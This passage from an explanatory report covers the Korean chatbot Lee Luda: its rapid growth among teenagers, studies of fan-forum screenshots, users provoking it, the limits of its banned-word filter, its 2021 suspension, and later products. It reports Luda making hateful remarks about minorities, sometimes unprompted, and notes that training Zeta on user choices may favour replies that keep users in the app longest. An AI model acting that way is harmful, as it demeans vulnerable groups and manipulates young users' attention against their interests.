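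Scatter Lab said that 99.56 per cent of Luda 2.0's replies in a random sample were safe, above its target of 99 per cent. At that rate, about one reply in 227 was unsafe, and someone who received 300 replies in a day would get one or two unsafe ones on average. Some users did chat that much. In a trial that October, the share who had more than 300 exchanges on their first day was 67 per cent higher than with the previous model. Users who set out to provoke Luda had caused much of the trouble in 2020, and the average is a poor guide to the replies they would get. To deal with them, the company added a system that detected and penalised abuse.

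In spring 2024, Scatter Lab moved further from the single AI friend by launching Zeta, an app where users create characters or choose existing ones, such as a gang boss or a school bully, and act out stories with them. Zeta runs on the company's own small language model, Spotwrite-1, and this time user feedback does shape the model. *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) reports that the app often has users choose between two replies, and that Scatter Lab uses their choices for further training. Jung Ji-su, who leads the product, told Moon that "accuracy is not the point", because unpredictability is part of the fun. Contradictions can do less harm when they come from a story character than from a friend, but training on what users enjoy may also favour replies that keep them in the app longest.

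Zeta had about 900,000 monthly users in August 2025, most of them probably under 20. Users spent an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day on it that June. Zeta was still Scatter Lab's main business in 2026, when Edaily reported that the company had set up a safety team under its chief executive to better protect Zeta's users. It is less clear whether Luda 2.0 is still available.

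## How fast did it grow, and what did people do with it?

Luda gained more than 750,000 users in about 20 days, most of them teenagers. Many chatted with it as they would with a friend or partner. Others tested its limits, harassed it or tried to get it to say something shocking.

### The first 20 days

Growth sped up after the new year. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* on 10 January 2021 that Luda had passed 320,000 users early that month. If that means 5 January, Luda gained about 23,000 users a day in its first two weeks and about 72,000 a day in the next six days. Moving the date by a few days changes these rates, but growth still speeds up. The first reports that users were sexually harassing the chatbot came out in the faster period, so some of the new users probably came out of curiosity about the controversy.

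Many users came back. About 210,000 of those 320,000 users chatted with Luda daily, far more than could have been new on any one day. Choi also gives a total of 70 million "conversations", which almost certainly means messages, since that is 219 per user in about two weeks.

None of the news reports defines a user, but the term probably covered any Facebook account that had sent Luda at least one message, even if the person never returned. In August 2021, Kim Jong-yoon told Chea that 820,000 people had talked to Luda, 70,000 more than the press had reported. Luda gained about that many users a day in its last week, so the press may have used a count from shortly before the end.

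The 85 per cent figure for teenagers dates from early January, and their share seems to have stayed similar. When the total had reached 750,000, Lee said over 80 per cent were teenagers, or at least 600,000.

Cho, who led a group of researchers studying Luda's users, credits the chatbot's rapid rise to its realistic replies. The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) also mentions their depth and natural tone. Being on Messenger must have helped too, because anyone who already used it could try Luda without installing anything. Much of the publicity then came from users who posted screenshots of their chats, and anyone who saw a funny or startling reply could ask Luda the same question a minute later. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

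### What users posted on a fan forum

Soon after the launch, fans opened a "Lee Luda Gallery" on DC Inside, a Korean site similar to Reddit. *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined how much users revealed about themselves to Luda and whether they were sincere. It used 639 gallery posts from 1 to 8 January 2021, each with a title and a screenshot of a chat.

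Three researchers labelled every post, revising their guidelines over five passes, and then labelled the whole set again without looking at their earlier decisions. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that raters would get by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of ratings that match and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters reached a kappa of 0.662 for self-disclosure and 0.534 for sincerity, which the researchers call moderate. If the raters used each label about as often as it appears in the final results, any two of them agreed on roughly 79 per cent of posts for self-disclosure and 69 per cent for sincerity.

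Users disclosed nothing personal in 54 per cent of the screenshots. They shared positive feelings or opinions in 23 per cent, negative ones (including insults to Luda) in 13 per cent, and plain facts, such as where they were, in 10 per cent.

To judge sincerity, the raters compared the chat with the title the user had given it. They labelled a post "double-faced" if the user was warm to Luda in the chat but mocking or negative in the title. They gave this label to 16 per cent of the posts, while in 8 per cent the user was warm in both. Another 13 per cent were sincerely negative, often because Luda had malfunctioned, and 10 per cent mainly expressed surprise, with titles such as "Is this really AI...?" The raters could not judge the remaining 54 per cent.

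The double-faced share is the least reliable of these results because the raters agreed less on that label than on any other (0.452). It also depends on treating the title as the user's real attitude. But users wrote the titles for strangers, and a teenager who had enjoyed an affectionate chat with Luda might well have joked about it in public. Some users were openly moved and described Luda as a true friend who gave them a connection they did not find with other people.

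### Why they were chatting

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) sorted the chats in the same 639 screenshots by subject and purpose in a companion paper, *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*. Users were talking to Luda as a friend or romantic partner in 42 per cent of the chats. Hate speech, controversial issues, sexual perversion or harassment made up 23 per cent, and the rest were introductions, simple games and chats that fitted no category.

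The researchers judged a user's purpose from both the chat and the title. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, later reused the labels after dropping 30 screenshots on which the raters had failed to agree. That left 609:

| User's purpose | Screenshots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test, just conversation | 300 | 49% |
| Testing Luda's technical ability | 109 | 18% |
| Drawing out its views on social issues | 70 | 11% |
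| Dating it or "taming" it | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Getting private information | 20 | 3% |

"Taming" means making the chatbot submissive for sexual or mental satisfaction. The raters did not count ordinary love talk as taming, so a romantic chat could still be rated "no test".

About half the users in this sample were just chatting, and those who tested Luda were most often motivated by fairly innocent curiosity about how well it worked. But the other four purposes account for 200 screenshots, or about a third, which is a lot for a forum of fans.

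The share among users in general could have been higher or lower. People are more likely to post shocking chats than dull ones, so testing and abuse are probably overrepresented on the forum. But the researchers deliberately ended their sample at 8 January, before trolls arrived in large numbers, so they missed what may have been the worst days. They also counted posts rather than people, and one user could have contributed several.

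The screenshots show that Luda sometimes made offensive remarks without being provoked. Cho and colleagues found that in some of the chats about hate speech or social issues, Luda had raised the controversial subject first, with a user who was not testing the chatbot. They don't say how many chats this happened in.

### The pilot and the list of banned words

Scatter Lab meant the list of banned words from its six-month pilot to prevent such remarks. According to Buaeri, in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, the company added a filter whenever testers found discriminatory terms or hateful expressions about a particular group. The list could therefore only cover what some 2,000 testers had brought up.

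Luda had 2,000 testers in its pilot and 820,000 users after the launch, 410 times as many. Suppose one person in 10,000 would ask a question that brings up a particular offensive reply. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 testers would ask it is about 18 per cent, so the pilot would probably miss the reply. Among 820,000 users, about 82 would ask it, and any one of them could post a screenshot. This assumes that the testers behaved like the public. They were probably better behaved than anonymous teenagers on a forum, since they had agreed to help a company test its product, so the pilot's chance of finding the reply was probably even lower.

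A larger pilot would have produced a longer list of banned words, but much of what Luda said about minorities contained no slur. Luda called lesbians "creepy" and the subway seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting", and made similar remarks about Black people and disabled people. A student might also call cafeteria food "disgusting", so banning the word would have removed a normal part of a young woman's vocabulary, and Luda could still have expressed the same prejudice with another word.

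The prejudice often lay in the combination of question and answer. When a user asked about transgender people, Luda replied in part, "Don't repeat the same question. I said I don't like them", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*. The woman who first typed those words could have been talking about something unrelated. The reply doesn't name a group, so a filter that checks only replies would miss it. A filter on the user's question could have caught it, but blocking every mention of transgender people would also have stopped transgender users from talking about themselves.

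Kim gave Chea a similar example, saying that "I don't like that person" can be harmless or discriminatory depending on the context. So for the next version, he said, three people would check whether the data was discriminatory. This is better than a word list, but three people reading a sentence without its context would face the same problem as the filter.

Scatter Lab could also have asked Luda itself about minorities before the launch. Lee Jae-woong, the Daum founder who had criticised the character's age and sex, proposed on 10 January that the company suspend Luda until it passed at least a minimal test for discrimination and hate, according to Buaeri, in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*. In an afternoon, a tester with a list of the groups that South Koreans commonly insult could have asked most of the questions that caused the outrage.

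### Were the screenshots genuine?

Asked in August 2021 whether Luda had repeated sentences from its database, Kim said that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were "either manipulated or mosaics". He had just been talking about bank accounts and addresses, not Luda's offensive comments, which he did not dispute when Chea raised them separately. The company had already apologised for those comments in January.

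The claim is weaker than it sounds, even as a defence against the charge of leaking personal data. In Korean, a "mosaic" usually means the pixelation that hides a face or a name. If Kim meant that, some of the 19 screenshots may have been genuine, with somebody's details covered up by the user. He did not say how many were pixelated and how many were fakes. Scatter Lab had also admitted in January that its filter had missed some real names, Yonhap reported.

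### The suspension

By 10 January, users were using a hashtag to call on Scatter Lab to stop the service. The company had at first defended Luda, saying the chatbot needed more education and would settle down in time, but it backed down within days of Kim's 8 January blog post.

The suspension probably began on Monday 11 January, though some sources say 12 January. Buaeri describes a company statement from that Monday afternoon, which apologised for the discriminatory remarks and announced a break to improve the service. Yonhap reported two days later that Luda went offline on the Monday, and Chae also gives Monday in a report of 14 January. The later date comes from Lee and from Chea's interview, which was published seven months after the suspension in the same newspaper that had originally reported Monday. Perhaps some users could still reach Luda on the Tuesday, but the company had announced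 its decision by then.

### Luda as an only friend

The letters Kim cited when defending Luda's return are good evidence that some users missed it. But they can't show how many saw it as "the only friend that loved them", as he put it, or whether talking to it had made them less lonely.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST), later studied the second question with Luda 2.0. For *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, they asked university students who had never used Luda to chat with it at least three times a week for four weeks in autumn 2023. The results cover 176 students, half of them women, who filled in questionnaires at the start, after two weeks and at the end.

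UNIST announced in a press release that loneliness had fallen by 15 per cent and social anxiety by 18 per cent. In the paper's own averages, loneliness fell only from 27.97 to 26.39, or 5.6 per cent, and social anxiety from 25.3 to 23.2, or about 8 per cent. The release doesn't explain the higher figures. It also says that the chatbot relieved loneliness more in resilient users, but the paper found that more resilient students were slightly lonelier at the end, other things being equal.

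Both declines were statistically significant, but the study had no control group, so nobody knows whether the scores would have fallen without Luda. The students began somewhat lonelier than Korean students in earlier research, with an average score of 27.97 against 21.46, and groups that start with unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average whatever they do. The drop in loneliness was also only about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary between people, so it could easily have come from the time of year or from taking part in a study. Depression, general anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

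Students who had confided more in Luda were less lonely at the end, after allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. This might mean that confiding helps, or that students who were feeling better found it easier to open up. If confiding helps, many people on the fan forum in 2021 were unlikely to benefit, since more than half of their screenshots contained nothing personal.

The students' written comments are closer to what Kim described. They mentioned Luda's empathy 59 times and its value as a casual conversation partner 51 times, though only 12 comments described it as an intimate companion. The researchers had not looked for people without friends and, for safety, had excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, so their sample may have included few users like those who wrote to Kim. The most common complaint, made 54 times, was that Luda forgot what students had told it. Thirteen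 students also complained that it kept messaging them when they did not want to talk.
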